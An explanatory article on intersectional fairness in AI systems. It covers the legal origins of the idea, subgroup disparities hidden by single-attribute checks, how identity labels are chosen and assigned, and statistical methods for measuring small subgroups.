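# Fairness across intersecting identities: choosing labels, handling small subgroups and evaluating many groups

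## What is intersectional fairness, and why do single-attribute checks miss harm?

Intersectional fairness requires an AI system to treat people acceptably at every combination of characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, as well as on each characteristic alone. A system can pass a check on each characteristic and still treat people with a particular combination badly. For example, a lender's model might approve women about as often as men, and Black applicants about as often as white applicants, but still reject half of the Black women who would have repaid. An auditor who compares approval rates only by sex and by race separately will miss this problem.

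### Where the idea comes from

The idea began in employment law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the law professor Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) argued that American courts took a "single-axis" view of discrimination, treating it as based on either race or sex. She wrote that race cases centred on Black men and sex cases on white women, and that the law protected Black women only where their experience matched that of either group.

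Her first example was *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, a suit by five Black women over layoffs at the company's St. Louis plant. The fullest figures are in the Eighth Circuit's ruling on appeal, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired 6 Black women as production workers in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. After a recession began, the company cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378 in January 1974. It laid off the newest workers first, including every Black woman in production.

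The women argued that the seniority rule perpetuated the earlier exclusion. The trial court considered sex and race separately. Because General Motors had hired women before 1964, the judge saw no sex discrimination for the rule to perpetuate, although those women were white. The judge thought the race claim belonged with a separate race suit against the company. He called a claim by Black women as such a "super-remedy" that went beyond what the law's drafters intended, and worried about new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The appeal judges did not fully accept this reasoning. After two new Supreme Court decisions, they upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent the rest back to the trial court.

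Three years later, another appeal court, the Fifth Circuit, reached the opposite conclusion in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980). Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, had applied for several promotions at a Texas non-profit, and every post went to a man or to a woman who was not Black. The trial court found no race discrimination, because the man who got the last post was Black, and no sex discrimination, partly because women held 16 of the 36 supervisory jobs. The Fifth Circuit held that an employer's fair treatment of Black men and white women is irrelevant to whether it discriminates against Black women.

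### The basic measures

Fairness researchers quantify the same problem. They check for unfair treatment along a *sensitive attribute*, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability (some writers call this an "identity axis"). A *marginal group* is everyone who shares one value of one attribute, such as all women. A *subgroup* is everyone who shares values on two or more attributes, such as Black women, or Black women over 60. The table gives invented results for a lending model and 1,000 applicants, with rates rounded to whole numbers.

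| Group | Applicants | Would repay | Approved | Would repay and approved | Selection rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 40 | 20 | 11 | 10 | 28% | 50% |
| Black men | 160 | 80 | 79 | 70 | 49% | 88% |
| White women | 400 | 200 | 187 | 166 | 47% | 83% |
| White men | 400 | 200 | 173 | 154 | 43% | 77% |
| All women | 440 | 220 | 198 | 176 | 45% | 80% |
| All men | 560 | 280 | 252 | 224 | 45% | 80% |
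| All Black applicants | 200 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 45% | 80% |
| All white applicants | 800 | 400 | 360 | 320 | 45% | 80% |

A group's *base rate* is the share of its members whose true outcome is positive, here meaning they would repay. It is 50% in every row. The *selection rate* is the share of the group that the model approves. The *true positive rate*, or TPR, is the share that the model approves among people whose true outcome is positive. For Black women, it is 10 of 20.

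Two common fairness rules use these rates. *Statistical parity* requires equal selection rates across groups. *Equal opportunity* requires equal TPRs, and Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) adapt it for their experiments in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*. An auditor can check statistical parity without knowing anyone's true outcome, but where base rates differ, even a model that predicts perfectly will break the rule. Equal opportunity avoids that problem but requires data on true outcomes, which are harder to get. For example, a lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

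In the table, both rules hold exactly for sex and for race. Yet the model approves only 50% of creditworthy Black women, against 88% of creditworthy Black men. This can happen because a marginal group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, weighted by size. At the common TPR of 80%, the model would have approved 16 of the 20 creditworthy Black women, but it approved 10. White women get six more approvals than the common rate would give them, which brings the rate for all women to 80%. Black men also get six more, which brings the rate for all Black applicants to 80%, and white men get six fewer, which does the same for men and for white applicants. Six approvals change the rate by 30 percentage points for Black women but only 3 for white men, so a few offsetting decisions elsewhere can hide a greater harm when the subgroup is smaller.

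*Disaggregated evaluation* means measuring performance separately for each group. An auditor who does this by sex and then by race gets only the last four rows of the table, because the first four require grouping people by both attributes at once.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) give an extreme example of this pattern in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Their hypothetical population splits evenly by race (Black or white) and by sex, with the two attributes independent, so each of the four subgroups is a quarter of the whole. A classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. Half of all women are white and half of all men are Black, so it accepts 50% of each sex, and likewise 50% of each race. Statistical parity holds perfectly on either attribute alone, while Black women and white men have a selection rate of zero. If the true outcome is a coin flip unrelated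 to race or sex, the TPRs are also 50% for each race and each sex, but either 0% or 100% for each subgroup.

Nobody has to design such a classifier on purpose. Kearns and colleagues report similar violations after applying standard training methods to real datasets. Jefferies' workplace offers a small human parallel, too: a white woman and a Black man had held the two posts that came open there. (A warning about vocabulary: Kearns and colleagues use "equal opportunity" for equal false positive rates, meaning the share of people with a negative true outcome whom the system wrongly accepts.)

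In this example, white men fare as badly as Black women, which shows a difference between the arithmetic and Crenshaw's argument. She was writing about people burdened by both racism and sexism, and she held that the combined effect is more than the sum of the two. A table of selection rates doesn't record the history of racism and sexism. Wang and colleagues make a related complaint, that perhaps the best-known technical papers on fairness for many groups never use the word "intersectionality" and so leave out the literature on it. In a footnote, Crenshaw observes that a white man who claims reverse discrimination is also combining race and sex, yet she could find no court that had rejected such a claim for that reason.

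### Gender Shades and what came after

The best-known early measurements on commercial products come from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces in photographs as male or female. Existing test sets had too few darker-skinned women. One US government benchmark of 500 people included 22 (4.4%). So the researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each portrait by sex and by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology, and a dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

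IBM's service misclassified 20.3% of women and 5.6% of men, and 22.4% of darker-skinned people and 3.2% of lighter-skinned people. These single-attribute checks revealed a problem but understated it, since the error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. The single-attribute results for Face++ were more misleading. Its error rate was 16.5% for darker-skinned people overall, but 34.5% for the women and 0.7% for the men, who were the subgroup it classified best. Microsoft's error rates ranged from 20.8% for darker-skinned women to zero for lighter-skinned men.

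The European portraits tended to be sharper, so photo quality could also have explained the results. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, where image quality was consistent and skin types varied. On that subset, Microsoft's service misclassified only darker-skinned women.

Those figures are out of date, because all three companies soon released new versions. In a repeat test on the same faces in August 2018, the gap between the best and worst subgroup had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon, which the first audit had left out, had an error rate of 31.4% on darker-skinned women in the repeat test. Publicly naming the companies probably helped reduce the gaps, although there is no 2017 figure for Amazon to compare against.

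Similar gaps have since been found in a higher-stakes task, searching police records for a suspect's face. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the algorithm used for these searches in the UK's Police National Database. A false positive here is a search that returns a match for someone who is not in the database. According to The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025), the false positive rate at a lower setting was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black people combines two very different rates, 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, and is far from both.

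The Home Office replied that it had since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. That does not rule out bias, because a test with few people in a subgroup can easily miss a real gap. In November 2026, police inspectors were still warning that the search algorithm more often wrongly flags people from ethnic minorities, according to a second-hand account in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

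### How fast subgroups multiply

Two attributes with two values each make four subgroups, which are easy to compare by eye. With n binary attributes there are 2ⁿ subgroups, so five attributes give 32 and ten give 1,024. Many attributes have more than two values, in which case the number of subgroups is the product of the number of values each attribute has.

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count the subgroups in a plausible European audit. They take three binary attributes (whether a person is non-white, is cisgender, and has a same-sex orientation), a gender attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 subgroups. They think this number may be conservative, since Europe has more ethnic groups and nationalities and they left out age,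 which the law also protects. Adding five age bands would bring the total to 12,960.

The 2,592 groups are only the finest divisions. An auditor will usually also want results for coarser groups, such as Roma women of any nationality. If each attribute can either take one of its values or be left open, the same six attributes define 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 10 × 13 = 14,040 groups, including the group of everyone. This supports the *DeGraffenreid* judge's point about how quickly combinations multiply, though not necessarily the judge's conclusion.

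As the number of subgroups grows, each one has less data. A test set of 10,000 people split evenly across 2,592 subgroups has fewer than four people in each. Real populations are far less evenly spread, so some subgroups will have even fewer. The same problem arose in court in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, another case Crenshaw discusses. The judges would not let a Black woman represent all women in a suit over promotions, so she had to rely on statistics about Black women alone. There were so few Black women that promoting just two would have brought them up to their expected share of supervisors, and the court would not infer discrimination from so small a shortfall.

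Much of the technical literature does not yet address intersecting identities. Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 widely cited papers that propose fairness algorithms. Only 16 of the methods could handle anything beyond a binary attribute, and only 7 of those papers reported results on more than one identity axis.

They identify three practical problems for teams that do take on intersections. First, the team has to choose which identity labels to use, knowing that too many will make the computation unmanageable and too few may hide the people most at risk. Second, it has to train a model when some subgroups supply only a few examples. Third, it has to evaluate the result across many groups at once, using measures that researchers mostly devised for two. With 2,592 subgroups, there are more than 3.3 million pairwise gaps instead of one.

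## Which identity labels should a dataset record and a model use?

To compute a true positive rate for Black women over 60, someone first has to decide who counts as Black and who counts as a woman. A team building a dataset chooses which attributes to record, how finely to divide each one, and who assigns the labels. A lender, for example, might record race and sex but not disability. It might offer applicants a single "Asian" box or list Hmong, Japanese and Cambodian separately, and it might ask applicants for their race or guess it from their surnames. These choices limit what a later audit can find. If the lender doesn't record disability, auditors can't check whether its model fails disabled women.

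The team can train a model with coarse group labels and check the results on finer groups. In some experiments, this worked better than using fine groups for both.

### Which attributes to record

Wang and colleagues suggest that deciding which identity labels to use depends largely on knowing the context. Crenshaw studied race and sex because discrimination law had failed Black women on those two attributes, and a team can likewise start from known patterns of discrimination in its own field.

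It also helps to ask how the system could cause harm. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled faces by skin type, which makes sense for software whose only input is a photograph. If a lending model, which doesn't use photographs, treats racial groups differently, the cause is more likely to be something like income or address. These reflect how people have lived and how others have treated them, so race is probably a more useful label than skin type for that model.

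Recording an attribute may still achieve little if its groups are too mixed. Wang and colleagues call a group homogeneous if a model does best by treating all its members alike. They expect coalitions to be less homogeneous than most groups, because the members may share a hardship and a political cause rather than a trait. Their example is disability. A deaf applicant and one who uses a wheelchair may look quite different in the data. "Asian Pacific Islander" also began as a coalition in the late 1960s, when organisers inspired by the Black civil rights movement set out to unite disparate groups.

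Even datasets built for fairness work can use very coarse groups. *About Face* (2021), a survey of how researchers evaluate facial recognition, gives the example of DiveFace, which was meant for training unbiased face recognition but sorts everyone into three ethnic categories. An audit using those labels can find gaps between the categories but not within them.

### Who assigns the label

A person can report their own identity label, an annotator can judge it from the person's appearance, or a program can infer it from a name, an address or a photograph. Each of these methods produces its own errors.

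People know best how they identify, so self-reports are the natural choice when a dataset needs to record identity. But nobody can verify most of them, some people skip the question, and answers depend on the options offered. Whoever processes the answers can also simplify or reclassify them. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026), a study of AI image editors, used ethnicity that its 30 participants had reported through a recruitment platform, simplified to one category per person, so two participants appear only as "Mixed". The Census Bureau (2024) explains that when Americans write in a detailed answer on a census form, staff use a code list to assign it to a broader category.

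Annotators can judge only what they see. Synthetic faces have no person to ask, so in *MIBE* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, the researchers themselves labelled demographic attributes "as depicted". An annotator's judgement of a real person's photograph may differ from that person's own answer. The difference matters less if the harm comes from appearance, since a face classifier or a prejudiced interviewer also reacts to what is visible, but it matters a great deal if the auditor presents the result as a finding about how people identify.

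Inferring identity labels is inexpensive and works on existing data, but it can make a dataset look more balanced than it is. *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a study of how people judge the similarity of faces, used images chosen to be diverse across intersecting groups, but algorithms and annotators had inferred the group labels. The researchers warn that their image set may therefore be demographically biased. Labels inferred from surnames can also be wrong because people may change their surnames when they marry.

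Labelling errors distort results most for small subgroups. The invented lender's model approved 10 of 20 creditworthy Black women (50%) and 166 of 200 creditworthy white women (83%). Suppose a program guesses race from surnames and mislabels 10% of each group. It will label 38 of these women as Black, of whom 18 are Black and 20 are white. If the errors are unrelated to approval, the model will have approved about 26 of those 38, or 67%. The measured gap between Black and white women shrinks from 33 percentage points to 15, although the model hasn't changed. The white women's rate barely moves, because only 2 of the 182 women labelled white are Black.

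Errors in identity labels that are related to the outcome could make the measured gap between groups too large or too small. For instance, a program that infers race from photographs might fail on the same faces as the system under audit.

### How the US government has revised its categories

Every US census since 1790 has recorded race, but the way the government measures it has changed substantially (Mandapat, *Counting Race*, 2025). Since 1977, Statistical Policy Directive No. 15 has set the minimum categories for federal data. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised it in 1997 and 2024. In its notice of the latest revision, OMB (2024) calls the categories "sociopolitical constructs" and says they are not an attempt to define race biologically or genetically. The table draws on that notice and on the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy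 Directive No. 15* (2026).

| Version | Minimum categories | Rule for assigning them |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | American Indian or Alaskan Native; Asian or Pacific Islander; Black; White. Hispanic origin is a separate ethnic category | For people of mixed background, the category that best reflects how their community recognises them |
| 1997 | As in 1977, except that Asian people and Pacific Islanders (including Native Hawaiians) get separate categories. Hispanic or Latino remains a separate ethnic category | Self-identification preferred; people may mark more than one race |
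| 2024 | One combined question, with Hispanic or Latino and Middle Eastern or North African as categories alongside the others | Self-identification; people select all that apply |

One reason for the latest revision was that many people could not find a category on the form that described them. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino, over 23 million people, either reported no race or were classified as "Some Other Race" alone. The Census Bureau had already tested alternatives in 2015 on a nationally representative sample of 1.2 million housing units. With a combined question, far fewer Hispanic respondents chose "Some Other Race".

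The same test shows that people's answers can change with the options offered. Without a Middle Eastern or North African box, 90.8% of Armenian respondents chose White. With the box, 79.0% chose White and 12.6% chose the new category. Some members of the public had asked OMB to include Somalis in the new category too, but none of the Somali respondents selected it, and 94.2% chose Black or African American.

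Afro-Latino people are the most relevant case for an intersectional audit because they belong to two of the listed groups. Some commenters feared that many of them would tick only "Hispanic or Latino" on a combined question. The 2015 test found no significant difference in the estimated number of Afro-Latino people, which is fairly strong evidence about the total. In separate interviews, however, about half of the Afro-Latino participants selected only "Hispanic or Latino" on the combined question, although they had also selected "Black or African American" when they were recruited. An audit that relied on answers to the combined question would miss the women in this group when it looked for Black Latinas.

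Comparisons over time have the same problem. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the number of Americans identifying with two or more races rose from 9 million (2.9%) in 2010 to 33.8 million (10.2%) in 2020, and that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to better question design, coding and processing. If a model's error rate for multiracial people changed between those years, the cause could be a change in who was counted as multiracial.

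The 2024 standard may not last. OMB began a new review of it in 2025 (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025). OMB (2026) has since given agencies until March 2027 to submit plans for adopting it, and the final deadline for compliance is September 2029, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. In May 2026 the Census Bureau announced that its main annual survey, the American Community Survey, would keep the 1997 categories in 2027, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection on Race and Ethnicity* (2026). That survey supplies widely used test data for fairness research, including the data in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Benchmarks that use its 2027 race categories will therefore group Middle Eastern and North African people with white people.

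In September 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) proposed restricting demographic questions on the ten-yearly census, which it thinks "should be colorblind". The census would stop asking about race and ethnicity, but the bureau could still ask about them on other surveys and draw on government records. Civil rights advocates object that the change would give the government more power to decide people's race. As Contreras notes, the bureau already combines records to determine race when it works with administrative data, but it hasn't said whether that method would replace people's own answers in 2030.

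### A worked example: Sony AI's FHIBE

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) shows what careful label design looks like and what it requires. Sony AI published it in 2025 to test computer vision systems on tasks such as face detection and identity verification. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from around the world, who consented to take part and were paid (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*). Its terms forbid using it to train models, except for methods that detect or reduce bias.

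*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews, Bourke and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which the people photographed supplied most of the demographic labels themselves. The paper's supplement lists the exact options.

| Attribute | Options | What Sony AI releases |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | Five world regions (required) and 22 sub-regions (optional); several answers allowed | Each person's answer |
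| Pronouns | She, he, they, ze, none of the above, or prefer not to say; several answers allowed | Each person's answer |
| Age | A number | Each person's answer |
| Skin tone | Six shades, once for natural tone and once for apparent tone in the photograph | Each person's answer |
| Disability (optional) | Six kinds of difficulty, such as hearing or walking, none of the above, or prefer not to say; several answers allowed | Totals only |

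Recording both ancestry and skin tone lets an auditor study background and appearance separately. The two skin-tone labels distinguish a person's skin tone from how it appears in the photograph, which can change with the lighting. Quality checkers could add their own label for apparent skin tone if they thought the original was wrong. For ancestry, pronouns and age, they could check only for systematic errors, and the team accepted those answers as given.

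FHIBE records ancestry by geography instead of race, which changes how people are grouped. An American with Egyptian parents would fall under Africa in FHIBE, under Middle Eastern or North African in the 2024 federal standard, and under White in the 1997 one. A model could therefore show a gap for "African" people in one audit and none for "Black" people in another without either audit being wrong.

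The design called for roughly equal numbers, or about 40 people, in each of 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. In practice, younger people and people with African or Asian ancestry are over-represented, while older people and those with lighter skin are under-represented. Finer labels would have left fewer people in each group. If the 50 groups are based on the five regions, switching to the 22 sub-regions would produce 220 groups with an average of nine people each.

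Good labels don't make a sample representative. FHIBE's participants had to be adults who could pass a short English test, and the project excluded residents of mainland China and four US states, including California and Texas. Nature Asia (2025) reports that FHIBE has more self-reported information than the 27 earlier datasets its creators compared it with, but that they found it challenging and expensive to make.

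### Do finer labels make a fairer model?

Wang and colleagues used data about Californians from the 2018 American Community Survey to test whether a model does better when trained on fine identity labels. If an audit will compare Hmong, Cambodian and Japanese people, a model trained on those labels would seem likely to do better than one trained only on the label "Asian".

The researchers compared an ordinary three-layer neural network with five algorithms designed to make predictions fairer. The network received each person's demographic labels along with their other details. The fairness algorithms, which the researchers refer to by three-letter codes, work as follows.

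| Algorithm | How it tries to equalise true positive rates |
|---|---|
| RWT | Gives positive examples from a group less weight in training if the group's TPR is above the overall rate, and more weight otherwise |
| RDC | Turns the goal into a series of ordinary classification problems in which some mistakes cost more than others |
| LOS | Adds a penalty to the training objective based on the largest ratio between groups' TPRs |
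| GRP | Combines several logistic regression models, allowing for groups that overlap |
| GRY | Runs a game between a learner, which builds classifiers, and an auditor, which looks for groups they treat unfairly; this is the method of Kearns and colleagues |

Instead of turning predictions into yes-or-no decisions, the researchers worked with probabilities. If yᵢ is person i's true outcome (1 or 0) and pᵢ is the predicted probability of a positive outcome, their measure of accuracy over n people is

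(1/n) × Σ [yᵢpᵢ + (1 − yᵢ)(1 − pᵢ)].

A prediction of 0.8 therefore scores 0.8 if the person's true outcome is positive and 0.2 if it is negative. A group's TPR is the average predicted probability among its members with a positive outcome. The *maximum difference* is the gap between the highest and lowest group TPRs. Because a model can do well on either accuracy or fairness while doing badly on the other, the researchers tuned each algorithm's settings to maximise the geometric mean of accuracy and one minus the maximum difference. They ran everything five times, with different random seeds and data splits, and calculated 95% confidence intervals.

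In the main experiment, the researchers gave each algorithm the same people under three labelling schemes. The first treated Asian and Pacific Islander people as one group. The second separated Asian people from Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander people, as the 1997 standard does. The third used more than ten groups, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. The data also included White and Black people. Under every scheme, the researchers measured the maximum difference between the most detailed Asian and Pacific Islander groups. The two tasks were predicting income and predicting whether someone's journey to work takes more than 20 minutes.

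The finest training labels did not always give the smallest gap. On the travel time task, the smallest maximum difference between the fine groups (0.03 ± 0.01) came from GRY trained with two groups instead of the fine labels. Other combinations of task and algorithm did best with the finest labels.

Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons why coarser labels can help. A model with few examples of a group may overfit, learning patterns in those examples that don't hold for other members of the group. Some groups may also be similar enough, for a given task, that the model benefits from pooling them.

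This refutes the idea that finer training labels always help, but it gives little guidance on how often they hurt, because the evidence covers only one state, one year and two tasks. The travel-time task is also an odd test of fairness, since the researchers had to imagine a setting, such as a travel subsidy, in which someone would benefit from being predicted to have a long commute. They also kept only groups with at least 300 people, including at least 30 with each outcome, which left out the groups most prone to overfitting.

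Comparisons between algorithms also need some caution, because GRY used simple linear models while the baseline was a neural network. Comparing the same algorithm under different labels is safer, and the best labeling scheme varied in those comparisons too.

### What should a model do with "Other"?

Any list of categories leaves some people out, and datasets often group them together as "Other". The people in this group may still have something in common. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that, in the 2000 US census, 97% of people who chose "Other" as their race also identified as Hispanic. For many of them, "Other" in effect served as the Hispanic category. A combined question like the one in the 2024 standard would move many of these people out of "Other", and those who remained might be much more varied.

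Social scientists commonly handle such a group in one of three ways, and Wang and colleagues tried each of them:

- **Separate:** treat "Other" as a racial group in its own right.
- **Redistribute:** give each person in "Other" the racial label of the most similar person in a named group. The researchers measured similarity by straight-line distance between people's recorded features.
- **Ignore:** leave the group out of training, then make predictions for its members anyway.

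This time they measured the same algorithms' accuracy for people in "Other". GRP and GRY cannot make predictions for a group that was absent from the training data, so there are no results for ignoring the group with those two.

Keeping the "Other" group separate was often best for predicting employment, which fits the census history. For predicting income, no treatment was best in every case, and redistributing the group's members worked better than keeping them separate for both RWT and RDC. Someone who knew that "Other" often meant Hispanic would have had good reason to keep the group separate, but doing so would have made income predictions less accurate with those two algorithms. The experiment tried only one simple way of redistributing people, and the researchers caution that other ways might give different results.

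### Train by experiment, evaluate in detail

Wang and colleagues use these results to give different advice for training and evaluation. For training, they advise a team to use its knowledge of the context to pick plausible sets of labels, then test which set works best for its own task and algorithm. A small group may do better if it is merged with a similar larger one. Wang and colleagues make an exception for methods that adjust a finished model's outputs, for example by setting a separate approval threshold for each group. These methods learn only one or two numbers per group, so they are less likely to overfit and can usually use finer labels.

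They recommend evaluating on the finest groups available. If those leave out identities that an expert would consider important, the team should think about collecting more labels. They also recommend showing error bars and reporting the larger group's results alongside, because small groups give noisy results.

The different treatment makes sense because adding a group to training can make the model worse, while adding one to an evaluation doesn't change the model. The main risk in evaluation is that someone misreads a noisy number. When collecting data, a team that records detailed labels can merge Hmong and Cambodian people into "Asian" at any time, but it can't split "Asian" later if nobody recorded the detail. The 2024 federal standard follows the same principle by requiring agencies to collect detailed categories by default, and these must add up to the minimum ones.

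However, in deciding which details the federal standard should collect, OMB chose the largest population groups within each minimum category, partly because small samples make differences harder to detect and increase the risk to privacy. That is reasonable for national statistics, but it leaves out the smallest groups, whose problems a broad average is most likely to hide.

### Objections to finer labels

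Privacy is the most practical objection. The more attributes a dataset records, the fewer people share any one combination, and the easier it is to identify someone. OMB lets agencies apply for an exemption from collecting detailed categories if the benefits don't justify the burden or the privacy risk. FHIBE's creators publish disability only as totals, which protects participants but prevents outside auditors from using the public data to compare disabled and non-disabled women of African ancestry. They still tell participants that they can't guarantee anonymity, because the dataset consists of photographs. The law may also restrict who can collect such data.

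One way to reduce the risk is to collect detailed labels only from a smaller group of volunteers and use them only for testing. FHIBE works roughly like this. This approach doesn't solve the problem for a lender, though, because volunteers may differ from the people who apply for loans.

Another objection is that categories can harm the people they describe. Multiracial and non-binary people often have to choose between a label that doesn't fit and "Other", and Wang and colleagues point to research on the harms of both. Letting people choose several labels, as FHIBE and the 2024 standard do, is more accurate, but the analyst must then decide whether someone who selects both Africa and Europe counts in both groups, in a separate mixed group, or partly in each. The political scientist Ange-Marie Hancock has proposed using fuzzy set theory, which allows partial membership in a group. That avoids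 a forced choice, but someone still has to decide how much a person belongs to each group.

A more radical response is to let an algorithm find the groups. In 2019, Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes proposed using unsupervised clustering, which sorts people by patterns in data without using labels, to discover "race-like" categories. Alex Hanna and colleagues criticised the proposal in 2020. Clustering could let an auditor look for disadvantaged groups without asking anyone to choose a category or relying on a list that a government may revise. But a cluster might not match any identity that its members recognise or any group that the law protects. It could also split a group that people have organised around, making discrimination against that group harder to detect.

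Wang and colleagues advise extreme caution about any regrouping. They warn that, without human oversight, an algorithm could move someone who identifies as non-binary into a gender they don't belong to. They think regrouping may be more acceptable when people who know the subject guide it, as with the racial category "Other". Yet their redistribution test was a simple form of automatic regrouping, and with two of the algorithms it made income predictions more accurate for the people it relabelled. Banning regrouping would therefore sometimes make predictions less accurate for those people. A reasonable compromise is to allow it in training where it demonstrably helps them, and to keep people's own answers for the evaluation, so that an auditor can still see how well the predictions serve people under the identity they chose.

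## How small can a group be and still be measured?

An auditor can calculate a rate for every subgroup in the test set, however small. But those rates describe only the people in the test set, and the auditor usually wants to know how the model will treat others like them. A different sample would have given somewhat different rates, and the difference is likely to be larger for smaller groups.

### Sampling error

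Suppose a model's true approval rate for a group is p, and the test set contains n of its members. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the rate in the sample and the true rate:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The table gives approximate values for a group whose true rate is 50%.

| People in the group | Standard error | Range containing about 95% of sample rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 percentage points | 19% to 81% |
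| 100 | 5 percentage points | 40% to 60% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 percentage points | 47% to 53% |

Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many people.

The standard error of a gap between two groups is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the groups' own standard errors. The smaller group usually contributes most of it. In the invented lending example, the model approved 10 of 20 creditworthy Black women and 70 of 80 creditworthy Black men. The gap is about 38 percentage points, with a standard error of 12. Its 95% *confidence interval* is 14 to 61 points, and intervals calculated this way contain the true gap in about 95% of samples. This is strong evidence of a gap, but its size is still very uncertain. If the lender had tested a quarter as many applicants and found the same rates, the interval would run from −9 to 84 points, and the lender could not rule out equal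 treatment.

True positive rates (TPRs) are harder to measure than selection rates because they include only people whose true outcome is positive. The lender can use all 40 Black women to estimate their selection rate, but only the 20 who would repay to estimate their TPR. In general, the n in the formula becomes n times the base rate. With a base rate of 10%, the standard error is about 3.2 times as large as it would be if the estimate used the whole group.

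*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) shows how small subgroups can be even in a test set of reasonable size. Its example is a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days, so that the hospital can offer them extra care. The 5,000 patients in the test set include 2,689 women, 620 women over 80 and 6 Hispanic women over 80. Four racial groups, four age bands and two sexes make 32 subgroups, of which 8 have fewer than 10 people and nearly half have fewer than 25. At the same proportions, the test set would need about 83,000 patients to include 100 Hispanic women over 80.

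The TPR for those six women may not exist at all. If each patient had a 10% chance of returning within 30 days, a group of six would contain no returning patients 53% of the time, leaving nothing to divide by. Herlihy and colleagues note that teams tend to drop such groups from the analysis or merge them into a catch-all "other". (Pooling information across related groups is another option, with its own assumptions.)

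### Testing small and large groups differently

The standard error formula is also unreliable for tiny groups because the auditor doesn't know the true rate p and has to substitute the sample's rate. If the model refused both members of a group of two, the sample's approval rate is zero and so is the calculated standard error, which wrongly suggests that there is no uncertainty about the group's true rate.

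Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose a procedure that switches methods when the data get thin. For each subgroup, it works as follows:

1. Count the people in four cells: positive and negative decisions inside the subgroup, and positive and negative decisions among everyone else.
2. If every cell has at least 30 people, use a large-sample test, known as a Wald test. Calculate the gap in selection rates and its standard error, and take 1.96 standard errors either side as the 95% interval.
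3. If any cell has fewer than 30, use a Bayesian method instead. Start with a *prior*, a distribution over the values that the four cells' population shares might take, and update it with the observed counts to get a *posterior*. Draw many sets of four shares from the posterior by simulation, calculate the gap in selection rates for each set, and keep the middle 95% of the gaps.
4. Report a disparity if the interval excludes zero.

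The Bayesian step combines a Dirichlet distribution, which describes sets of shares that add up to one, with a multinomial model of the counts, because this pairing makes the updating simple. The default prior treats every set of shares as equally plausible, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary person to each cell. A group with two refusals and no approvals then counts as having three refusals and one approval, so its estimated approval rate is 25% with a wide margin of error, instead of exactly zero.

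The rule of 30 applies to each cell, so a group of 210 people with only ten positive decisions still gets the Bayesian test. The table compares the two methods on Adult, a dataset of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Each interval estimates the gap, in percentage points, between the group's rate of positive predictions and everyone else's.

| Group | People | Large-sample interval | Bayesian interval |
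|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 whose race is recorded as "Other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The first large-sample interval is far too precise, and an auditor who relied on it would report discrimination based on two people. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that repeatedly resamples the data, gives the same interval because resampling two refusals can only produce refusals. For the larger groups, the two methods nearly agree.

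A drawback of the Bayesian method is that its results for tiny groups depend heavily on the prior. When Ferrara and colleagues replaced the flat prior with ones based on the training data, the upper end of the interval for the two girls fell from 48.8 points to between 0 and 3.7. Himmelreich and colleagues accept that Bayesian models may estimate fairness measures more accurately, but they prefer confidence intervals because they think these allow a kind of statistical and ethical analysis that Bayesian estimates don't. Ferrara and colleagues reply that Himmelreich and colleagues rely on large-sample results and offer no alternative for small groups. That criticism seems fair because the large-sample interval performs so badly for two people, although two people provide little information for any method.

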